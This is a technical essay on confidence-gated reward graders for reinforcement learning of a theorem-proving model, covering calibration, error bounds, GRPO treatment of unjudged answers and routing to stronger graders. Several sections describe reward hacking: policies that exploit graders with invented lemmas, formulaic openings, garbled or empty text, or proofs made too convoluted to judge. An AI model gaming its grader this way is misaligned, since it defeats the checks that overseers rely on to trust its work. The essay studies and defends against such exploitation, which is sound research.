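How strict the gate should be depends on what mistakes cost. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for this in the 1950s, for character-recognition machines that could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. Suppose a wrong verdict costs C_w, a withheld one costs C_h, and the verdict has probability q of being right. Using it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_w, so Chow's rule is to use it only when

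q > 1 − C_h / C_w.

If a wrong verdict does 20 times as much harm as a withheld one, the confidence limit should be 95%. Predicting only when confidence is high enough is called selective prediction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a policy's own answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds p.

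Chow's rule weighs each decision separately, which suits character recognition better than reinforcement learning. There, a false acceptance does little harm if it happens once but a great deal if the policy can learn to repeat it, and the laboratory can't know in advance which it will be. This is a reason to set the confidence threshold higher than the rule alone suggests.

The rule also needs calibrated confidence, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested what happens if one assumes it. They had GPT-4 pick the better of two texts, aiming to match human preferences at least 90% of the time on summaries and 85% of the time on chatbot answers. When they set the gate at those same confidence levels, GPT-4 met the target in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the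 summary data and in 0.1% of the splits for chatbot answers. A laboratory should therefore set its gate from the grader's measured errors and not from its reported confidence.

### Where the confidence comes from

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that much of the research on selective prediction assumes a useful confidence score already exists, or works on optimizing one. Whether language-model graders have a useful score is an open question, which can be tested with two measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

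When setting a confidence threshold, how well the grader's confidence ranks its verdicts by reliability matters more than whether that confidence matches its accuracy. If a grader is overconfident but ranks its verdicts well, the laboratory can compensate by raising the threshold, for example from 95% to 99.9%. If the ranking is no better than chance, no threshold will separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones.

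The measure of confidence that takes the least compute is the probability the grader assigns to the words of its verdict. Another is the confidence the grader states when asked. In a comparison by Jung and colleagues on chatbot answers, GPT-4's token probability had an AUROC of 0.642 and its stated confidence 0.550. Both were overconfident, with calibration errors of about 0.22. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, both AUROCs were below 0.5, so keeping only the verdicts with high confidence would have been slightly worse than keeping a random selection.

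Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by simulating several annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with a few example judgements from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities, so confidence was low when the simulated annotators disagreed. This raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.723 and Mistral's to 0.632, and cut their calibration errors to 0.095 and 0.075.

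Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges, because models make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge accepted a certain flawed proof 30% of the time, nine independent judges would all accept it about 0.002% of the time, while two would both accept it 9% of the time.

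A fourth source is a small predictor that takes as input the grader's activations, the numbers the network computes while reaching its verdict. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model on the activations at the last token to predict whether a verdict was right. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on questions of correctness, the linear model's calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.202 for agreement across repeated verdicts. Measuring agreement also took about ten times as much compute as the linear model.

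The predictor kept its lead on JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark not seen in training (0.077, against 0.145 and 0.224). It did slightly worse than both alternatives on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The judges were right so often there that their overconfidence looked like good calibration, while the predictor was too cautious. For a gate that gives out reward, excess caution reduces coverage but doesn't let more flawed answers through.

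A predictor can be better calibrated without ranking any better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a similar predictor with the stated confidence of a model that forecasts news events. The predictor had half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093), but both ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs near 0.76. A laboratory that sets its gate from checked verdicts would have gained little from the predictor on those questions. But on questions from a news source outside the training data, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587.

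### How many verdicts to check

Suppose the mathematicians check n confident acceptances and find no flawed proof. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With 300 acceptances and no errors, the bound is 1%. With 60 it is about 5%, which is why the strictest gate in the invented table had a bound of 4.9% even though none of its acceptances was wrong.

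Any mistakes in the sample make the bound higher. If the mathematicians find 3 flawed proofs among 80 acceptances, the observed rate is 3.75%. The exact bound is the value of p at which 3 or fewer errors in 80 would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(80, k) p^k (1 − p)^(80 − k) = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 9.4%. The true error rate could be two and a half times the observed one. The same equation shows how many acceptances the laboratory must check to certify a given rate:

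| Flawed proofs found | Acceptances needed to certify 5% | Acceptances needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers hold only if the verdicts are independent, and verdicts on several proofs of the same theorem are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the standard correction for clustered samples, each group of eight is worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent answers. Three hundred clean acceptances in such groups would count as about 64, and the bound would be nearly 5% instead of 1%. To avoid this, the laboratory should check one proof per theorem.

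Testing many gates on one sample causes a further problem, because some gate may pass by luck. Jung and colleagues solve it by fixing the order of the tests. They begin with the strictest gate, calculate the exact upper bound on the judge's error rate, and move to a more lenient gate only while the bound stays below the target. To end up at a gate that is too lenient, the procedure would have to pass the first such gate it reached, and the chance of that is no more than the error probability chosen beforehand. (A laboratory has to begin at a gate that leaves enough verdicts to test, since even a perfect record on ten verdicts certifies almost nothing.)

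The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated chance of failure, δ. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration examples, the judge's confident verdicts agree with people at least 1 − α of the time. Jung and colleagues also use three judges in sequence, passing a comparison to a more expensive model only when the cheaper one's confidence is too low.

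They calibrated with 500 examples and set δ at 10%. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the procedure covered 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of the 1,000 splits. Without an upper bound, choosing the most lenient gate whose observed error rate was below the allowed level covered 57.7% with GPT-4 but met the target only 47.5% of the time.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

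The guarantee holds only if later answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from others. The procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging for grading an unfamiliar model, but none of those chatbots had been trained on the judge's verdicts.

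A change in the share of correct answers can break the guarantee, even if the grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the checker confidently accepts 60% of correct proofs and 3% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 300 correct and 15 flawed proofs, an error rate of 4.8%. If the laboratory then adds harder theorems and only 50 proofs in 1,000 are correct, the checker accepts 30 correct and about 29 flawed proofs, an error rate of 49%.

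On a fixed set of theorems, training would usually shift this share in the laboratory's favour, because the policy improves. But training also searches for answers that score well, which is the greater danger. Suppose one accepted proof in 1,000 relies on a lemma that doesn't exist, cited in a way that the checker always accepts with high confidence. A calibration sample of 300 acceptances would contain no example of this trick 74% of the time. In training, the policy might write 40,000 proofs. If the checker confidently accepted 10,000 of them, about ten would contain the trick.

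GRPO then makes the trick more common. On a theorem that the policy can't prove, the proof with the invented lemma may be the only one of eight that the checker accepts. That proof then gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each accepted proof when the checker accepts two. The 1% bound was correct when the laboratory calculated it, but the policy rarely used the trick then.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments without a gate. In one, a judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A gate would have helped only if the judge had low confidence when it accepted those answers. Gupta and Joshi suspect that measurements on fixed answers understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but they say no one has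 measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

The laboratory can recalibrate during training by drawing fresh proofs from the current policy. Mathematicians must read about 300 more accepted proofs for each new 1% certificate.

### Filtering labels before training

Another way to use confidence is to finish grading before the policy starts to learn. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a small "teacher" model answer questions, estimated which of its answers were right, and trained a larger "student" on the answers that seemed most trustworthy. The teacher's answers served as labels, so this is a form of weak-to-strong generalization in which the student is trained on only some of the weak labels.

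The estimate comes from a small neural network, the trust function. To train it, Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the teacher on questions with known answers and marked each response right or wrong. The network learned to predict the mark from the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each response. The researchers then used it to score the teacher's labels for questions from other datasets, without using the true answers, and kept the highest-scoring labels.

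On chess puzzles, the trust function had an AUROC of 0.956 when that token was at the end of the answer, but 0.744 when it was at the end of the question, before the teacher had written anything. The question alone therefore gives some warning of a mistake, but much less than the question and answer together, which supports setting the limit for each answer and not only for each problem. Reaching 0.956 took 50,000 labelled training examples; with 1,000, the AUROC was 0.842.

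Purity, the share of kept labels that were correct, varied widely by domain. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, it averaged 97.5% on five sets of multiple-choice questions and reached 95.3% on chess puzzles. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems, it was between 68% and 73%, depending on the teacher.

The average for Omni-MATH combines very different results for easy and hard problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the filter kept 416 labels. The easiest of five difficulty levels held only 12% of the problems but supplied 239 of these labels, about 80% of which were right. The two hardest levels supplied 51, of which only about ten were right. A confidence gate can thus act partly as a limit on difficulty, but the hard cases it lets through are much less reliable than the average suggests. The laboratory should measure errors among labels that pass the gate separately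 for long proofs.

Training on the filtered labels gave these results in mathematics:

| Teacher and student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 0.7 points |
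| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% | 0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 8.1 points |

The four Qwen student models were trained on Omni-MATH and tested on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The Llama student model was both trained and tested on MATH, the collection of competition problems described earlier.

The 4-billion-parameter student gained 11.1 points with filtering, which is 92.5% of the gain from true labels. But it gained 8.7 points without filtering, so the filter added only 2.4 points, and it added even less for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen students.

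The Qwen results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took more of the "unfiltered" labels from difficulty levels where the model was usually right. A plain random sample would probably have contained more errors, leaving the filter more to correct. Qwen models are also known to improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious, which may be why so many wrong labels did so little harm.

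Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the Llama experiment to address this second problem. The unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the filtered ones raised it by 5.3. This is the clearest evidence that the filter matters, but it comes from a single pairing, and the kept labels were 95% pure, far purer than those the Qwen students had.

On multiple-choice questions, the filter added between 1.0 and 6.2 points across eight students. Compared with using true labels, the results were statistically indistinguishable for five students, better for one and worse for two. A simpler filter, which used the teacher's token probability after five worked examples in the prompt, came within 0.6 points of the trust function for every Qwen student but scored up to 3.0 points lower for the OLMo models.

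In chess, four of the eight students did significantly better with filtered labels than with "true" ones. A 14-billion-parameter student, for example, solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 39.9%. This is partly because the labelled move isn't always the best one, and a chess engine often preferred the teacher's move when it differed from the label. The choice of puzzles mattered more, since the score was still 43.6% when Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but restored the labelled moves. Two of the OLMo students, however, scored about 12 points lower with filtered labels than with true ones.

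The trust function failed when the format of the task changed. Its average AUROC was 0.921 when it was trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied to others, but 0.556, barely better than chance, when it was trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions. Its calibration error remained low, at 0.034, so checking calibration alone would have missed the failure. For the theorem laboratory, a trust function trained on problems with numerical answers may therefore be useless on proofs.

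In most of these experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true answers to decide how many labels to keep, which a real laboratory couldn't do. So they also tested a threshold chosen from 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, aiming for at most 10% wrong labels. This threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles and met the target. But they calculated their bound on the share of wrong labels as if they had fixed the threshold in advance. After correcting for the 3,000 thresholds tried, the lowest bound was about 15%, so no threshold qualified.

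This is partly because the bound came from a cruder formula, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For 300 verdicts with no errors, it gives a bound of 7.1% at 95% confidence, while the exact calculation gives 1%. Exact bounds, tested in a fixed order from strict to lenient, would have made better use of the same puzzles.

### Fixed labels and live graders

In the mathematics experiments, the labels were fixed before training. The teacher answered each problem once, the trust function scored the answers, and GRPO then trained the student on the kept labels. Each kept label works as an answer key. If it is wrong, the student can learn that particular wrong answer, but no other wrong answer to that problem earns reward, however long or persuasive. About 130 of the 416 labels from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher were wrong, and these errors stayed the same throughout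 training.

A live grader judges whatever the policy writes next, so there is no fixed limit on the errors the grader can make. Each new style of answer the policy tries may expose another one.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a grader with a better record can be the worse one to use during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked any answer the program rejected. Using an off-the-shelf model for this second check raised average test accuracy from 55.0% with the program alone to 57.3%.

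Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model for verification. On a fixed set of difficult cases, the answers it accepted were correct more often than those the off-the-shelf model accepted (73% against 68%), and it recognized more of the correct answers (62% against 49%). But in training, the policy learned to exploit it, and even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. Separate tests showed that empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their reasoning. Verifiers that give a verdict directly were much more robust, and one showed no sign of being exploited when used in training.

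The contrast with *Trust Functions* is indirect, because neither study trained the same policy both with fixed labels and against a live grader. Training with fixed labels can still reward wrong answers, because the program that compares answers can make mistakes and the labels can contain systematic errors. If the teacher always forgets to convert units, for example, the student may learn to do the same on new problems.

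*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student will copy such errors. In its model, the teacher labels some inputs, sometimes wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Suppose most wrongly labelled inputs resemble many correctly labelled ones, and the student treats similar inputs alike. The student then can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting the similar inputs wrong, which training discourages. By the same reasoning, it can do well on inputs the teacher left unlabelled. But if the teacher gets every problem with units wrong, there are no correctly labelled neighbours to keep the student from copying the error. The theory also assumes that labels depend only on the input and stay fixed, which is true of a stored answer key but not of verdicts on a policy's changing answers.

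Without an answer key, the theorem laboratory could train the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy would write a batch of proofs, and the laboratory would grade and filter them, then train the policy on those that remained. This training can't uncover new errors in the checker, because the checker grades no new proofs while it runs. New errors can still turn up in the next round, when the batch comes from a policy that has learned from any flawed proofs the filter missed.

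Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained models on chess in rounds, using each student as the teacher for the next, larger one. The last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. They had enough labelled puzzles to train trust functions throughout the sequence, but the laboratory would need mathematicians to judge a new sample of proofs before each round.

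## What to do with an answer the grader will not judge

A confidence gate leaves the theorem laboratory with some proofs that have no usable verdict, and the laboratory has to decide how to handle them in training. It can drop only those proofs, or every proof of the same theorem. It can score them zero, as if the checker had rejected them, or give them a middle value such as 0.5. If the grader estimates its own uncertainty, the laboratory can keep the reward but subtract a penalty based on that estimate. It can also send the proofs to a stronger grader.

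The choice affects the other proofs of the theorem too, because GRPO scores each proof against the rest of its group.

### How GRPO sets its baseline

An update needs a baseline, the reward that counts as average for a given problem. PPO, the older algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, instead uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same problem, which takes much less compute. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO often uses many more answers per problem than earlier methods because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others.

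A group with equal rewards therefore provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and university researchers, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics. It found that all-correct groups became more common during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to learning. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups with equal rewards and draws new problems until the batch is full.

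### One group of eight

Suppose the checker accepts three of eight proofs, rejects two, and has no confident verdict on the other three. The table gives each proof's advantage (its reward minus the mean) before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the unjudged proofs | Mean | Push on accepted | Push on rejected | Push on unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
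| Score them 0.5 | 0.5625 | +0.4375 | −0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| Drop them | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | None |
| Drop the theorem | None | None | None | None |

Scoring the three unjudged proofs zero discourages them as much as the two rejected ones, even though the checker did not confidently reject them. If one of the three is a correct ten-page proof, the policy learns to avoid it.

The effect of giving unjudged proofs a score of 0.5 depends on the theorem. On a harder theorem, with one proof accepted, four rejected and three unjudged, the mean is 0.3125 and each unjudged proof scores 0.1875 above it, so training would encourage proofs that the checker can't judge on theorems where the policy usually fails. The neutral score is the mean score of the judged proofs, which is 0.6 for the original theorem and 0.2 for the harder one. Giving unjudged proofs that score has the same effect as dropping them,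 apart from a change in the standard deviation.

The pushes on accepted and rejected proofs are always one point apart, and the push on unjudged proofs depends on how the laboratory treats them. A flawed proof can therefore gain in two ways. One that would be rejected can be made so convoluted that the checker gives no verdict, and one that would go unjudged can be written in a style that the checker confidently accepts. If the laboratory drops unjudged proofs, the first change gains 0.6 and the second gains 0.4. If it scores them 0.5, each change gains 0.5. If it scores them zero, the first gains nothing and the second gains 1. The two gains always add up to one, so choosing a different fixed score weakens one incentive only by strengthening the other equally.

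### What each choice optimizes

A short derivation shows what training does on average. Let π be the probability that the policy gives to a proof, and let ∇ stand for the change in the policy's weights that raises a quantity fastest. For any score f that depends only on the proof,

∇E[f] = E[f ∇log π].

The basic update behind policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO raises the average score by making each proof more likely in proportion to its score.

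Now let g be 1 if the checker judges a proof and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reward. The coverage on this theorem is q = P(g = 1), and the mean reward among judged proofs is m = E[gr] / q. By the quotient rule,

∇m = (∇E[gr] − m∇q) / q.

Applying the identity to E[gr] and to q, which equals E[g], and multiplying by q gives

E[g(r − m)∇log π] = q∇m.

The left side is the average update when the laboratory drops unjudged proofs and compares each judged proof's reward with the mean reward of the judged proofs. The right side shows that this update raises m, the acceptance rate among judged proofs. The update does not directly reward the policy for writing proofs that the checker will judge.

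But m can rise without any improvement in the proofs. Suppose that of 1,000 proofs the checker accepts 375, rejects 250 and leaves 375 unjudged, so m is 0.6. If the policy makes 100 of the rejected proofs too convoluted to judge, m rises to 0.71. The update doesn't push the policy toward convoluted proofs, but some of the probability it takes away from rejected proofs can move to unjudged ones. In a very simple model, where the policy has one adjustable weight for each kind of proof (accepted, rejected and unjudged), the unjudged share grows whenever the checker rejects more proofs than it accepts. The laboratory should expect this growth on hard theorems and track coverage during training.

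If each unjudged proof instead gets a fixed score c, the average reward is qm + c(1 − q), and the update follows

q∇m + (m − c)∇q.

The extra term rewards higher coverage when c is below m and lower coverage when c is above it. With c at zero, the update raises qm, the chance that the checker confidently accepts a proof. The checker sometimes confidently accepts flawed proofs, so the policy can raise qm by rewriting unjudged proofs in a style the checker wrongly trusts. Dropping unjudged proofs removes the additional reward for writing proofs the checker will judge confidently, but it still rewards the checker's confident errors. In the group above, an accepted flawed proof still gets +0.4.

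Dropping the whole theorem whenever any proof lacks a verdict pushes the policy in the same average direction as dropping single proofs, but much more weakly. If coverage is 62.5% and each proof's chance of getting a verdict is independent of the others, the checker judges all eight proofs in 2.3% of groups, and the total push is about 4% as large. In practice, unjudged proofs would cluster on theorems that need long arguments. Complete groups would then be more common, but they would come mostly from theorems with short proofs. The confidence gate would therefore work much like a limit on difficulty.

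These formulas leave out two features of real training. GRPO estimates m from only a few proofs, and it divides by the standard deviation, which gives some theorems more weight than others. Small groups also make it easy to see the difference between dropping unjudged proofs and scoring them zero. If the checker accepts three proofs and leaves five unjudged, dropping the five teaches the policy nothing because the three remaining rewards are equal. Scoring the five at zero does produce an update, but it can only teach the policy which proofs made the checker confident.

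### What happened when researchers dropped answers

The closest real example of dropping individual answers comes from the *DAPO* experiments. An answer that reached the maximum length was cut off and, by default, penalized even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Removing these answers from the update instead of penalizing them raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%.

Later the team added a separate length penalty, which started at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480. With this change, the score rose from 38% to 41%. A similar penalty might help the theorem laboratory by discouraging the policy from writing ten convoluted pages to avoid rejection, but it would also discourage correct proofs that really need ten pages. *DAPO* used whole-number answers that a program could compare with a key, so its results provide little evidence about how either rule affects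 reward hacking.

An answer whose advantage is set to zero can still affect the update, because many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty still applies. To remove all of the answer's direct influence, the laboratory has to exclude it from both the advantage term and the penalty.

The evidence on dropping whole problems is more mixed. Dynamic sampling was the last addition to DAPO and raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling favours problems of medium difficulty, because it drops groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct, which very hard and very easy problems usually produce.

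*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies another side effect of keeping only groups that contain both successes and failures. When successes are rare, the policy mostly learns to avoid the particular failures it has produced rather than to repeat its successes. Suppose it proves a theorem 1% of the time. In groups of eight, a failed proof has only about a 7% chance of sharing its group with a successful one, and otherwise its advantage is zero. Keeping only the mixed groups therefore multiplies the average push against failed proofs by about 15, while the push toward successful ones hardly changes.

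In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and it used more compute. The paper suggests that removing correct answers can leave only poor ones to compare, so that a slightly less poor answer is reinforced. That explanation fits dropping single answers better than dynamic sampling, which discards complete groups. The risk is real for the theorem laboratory, because if the best proofs are long and the checker doesn't score them, mediocre short proofs will look good by comparison.

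### When the grader reaches no verdict on a whole group

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for this situation. Their policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Software then translates the candidate into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and tries to prove it correct. If this succeeds, the answers that match the candidate earn 1 and the others earn 0. If it doesn't, the candidate may be wrong, but the translation or the proof search may also have failed.

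The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Rule when Lean confirms nothing | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every answer zero | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Reward an answer chosen at random | 30.14% | 27.80% | 37.03% |
| Reward the most common answer | 28.26% | 30.55% | 34.16% |
| ResZero | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
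| For comparison: reward from an answer key | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

When the grader has no verdict on a problem, scoring every answer zero has the same effect as dropping the problem, because all the rewards are equal. On average, this beat random rewards by 4.1 points and rewarding the most common answer by nearly five.

ResZero, the rule that Chen and colleagues propose, is meant to get a training signal from these groups anyway. It gives the unconfirmed candidate a score slightly below zero and scores the remaining answers by how common each is among them. Suppose four answers are 12, the unconfirmed candidate, three are 15 and one is 20. With the paper's settings, each 12 scores about zero, each 15 scores +0.09 and the 20 scores −0.25. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each 15 has an advantage of +0.84, although nobody has checked that answer either.

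This may have worked because failure to confirm a candidate was evidence against it. The Lean software confirmed 88% of correct candidates on the training problems, so an unconfirmed one was fairly likely to be wrong. If a checker abstains on nearly all long proofs, its abstention is not evidence that a long proof is wrong.

ResZero's average lead of 1.3 points over scoring zero is also uncertain. As the paper describes it, rewarding the most common answer when Lean confirms nothing should be the same as ordinary majority voting, because the most common answer earns reward either way. But a separate run with majority voting scored 4.4 points higher for the smallest model and 7.3 points higher for the largest. Unless the two implementations differed in some other way, results varied between runs by more than ResZero's lead.

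### Lowering the reward when the grader is unsure

Softer rules keep every answer in the update and lower its reward as the grader's uncertainty rises. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of plausible rewards, with a mean and a standard deviation. The answer's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its range and those of other answers. The policy receives

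reward = mean − λu,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained a chatbot policy with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then fell. With the uncertainty penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps before it also fell. Without the penalty, the new reward model did about as well as the ordinary one, and a penalty five times stronger than the best setting kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. The win rates depend on GPT-4o-mini, which may share some of the reward model's mistaken preferences.

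Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value instead of subtracting from it:

score = μ / (1 + λU),

where μ is the estimated value of an action and U combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among simulated human annotators. Division pulls scores toward zero, so it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. If a laboratory gave rejected proofs −1, as some versions of GRPO do, this formula would soften the penalty for a flawed proof about which the checker was unsure.

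Singha tested the method mostly in small grid worlds, where an agent could collect misleading rewards by entering "trap" squares. In the largest comparison, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274. The agent's average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of that drop came from avoiding traps, but 1.23 is well below the 10 points for reaching the true goal, so the agent may often have missed the goal too. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots, but not on language models.

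The argument for the method assumes, as Singha states, that a reward is likely to be badly wrong only where uncertainty is high. Confident errors violate this assumption. Suppose a correct proof has a mean reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a flawed proof in a familiar style has a mean reward of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.01. With λ at 10, subtracting the penalty gives the correct proof 0.4 and the flawed one 0.7, so training would now favour the flawed proof.

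### Ensembles and shared errors

Earlier work estimated uncertainty from disagreement among several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining runs with different random seeds and fine-tuning the result of each run five separate times. The researchers then combined the models in groups of five. One method took the mean score minus the standard deviation, which gave an answer a lower reward when the models' scores for it differed.

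The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on answers like those in their training data. They disagreed much more on answers from a policy that had learned to score well with one of them. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a policy is exploiting one model's peculiarities.

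Ensembles gave better results than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But the policies still exploited errors that all five members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. Subtracting the members' disagreement from the reward had little effect on these errors because the members agreed on them.

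Pretraining five separate models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that need less, which put several output layers on one shared network, add several small sets of trainable weights to it, or average the weights of different reward models. These methods probably reduce diversity. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, and ensembles built on one shared network have this weakness because all their members come from the same run.

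### Sending unsure cases to a stronger grader

A stronger grader can judge the answer instead, so the laboratory doesn't have to invent a score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their weaker grader was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers, and their stronger grader was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

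A reward model's judgment can be uncertain because a comparison is unlike its training data or because the two answers are so close that people would disagree about them. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar comparisons but not with ties. The router therefore measures how far each comparison is from the training data and sends it to DeepSeek-R1 if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The results on RM-Bench, a test in which some of the worse answers have the more attractive style, were as follows.

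| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, routed by uncertainty | Accuracy, routed at random | Running time, routed by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 seconds |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 seconds |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 seconds |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

Routing by uncertainty was more accurate than random routing at every level. It took longer for the same number of calls (3,007 seconds against 2,615 at the 44.1% level) because DeepSeek-R1 spent more time on the harder comparisons. The number of calls therefore understates the time that routing by uncertainty takes.

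The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. Routing a similar share at random gave 28.5%, but routing 6.4% at random gave only 26.5%, worse than no routing. It's hard to see why a few better verdicts would do harm, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise. Or the two graders' scores may not have combined well, since Xu and colleagues gave each clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 a score close to certainty, while the reward model's scores varied.

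Comparing pairs also takes much more work as groups grow, since four answers make six pairs and eight make 28. A theorem checker that grades each proof separately would send on only three proofs from the group of eight.

A cheaper option is to have the same grader judge the answer again. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that first gives a one-token verdict on two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, it writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. To keep the model from just repeating its first verdict, they trained it on each comparison twice, once with each possible first verdict filled in. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8% with no reflection, 81.1% with reflection only in unsure cases, and 82.9% with reflection every time.

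*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a related approach in which a router chooses among several reward models, for example by picking one for each batch of problems. This can help if the models have different strengths, but none is necessarily more reliable than the others on unfamiliar answers.

The theorem laboratory's mathematicians are its strongest graders, but they can't read every unjudged proof. If they can read only one in ten, the laboratory should choose those proofs at random and drop the rest. If it chose the ones that look promising, the policy could increase its chance of reward by making flawed proofs look promising.

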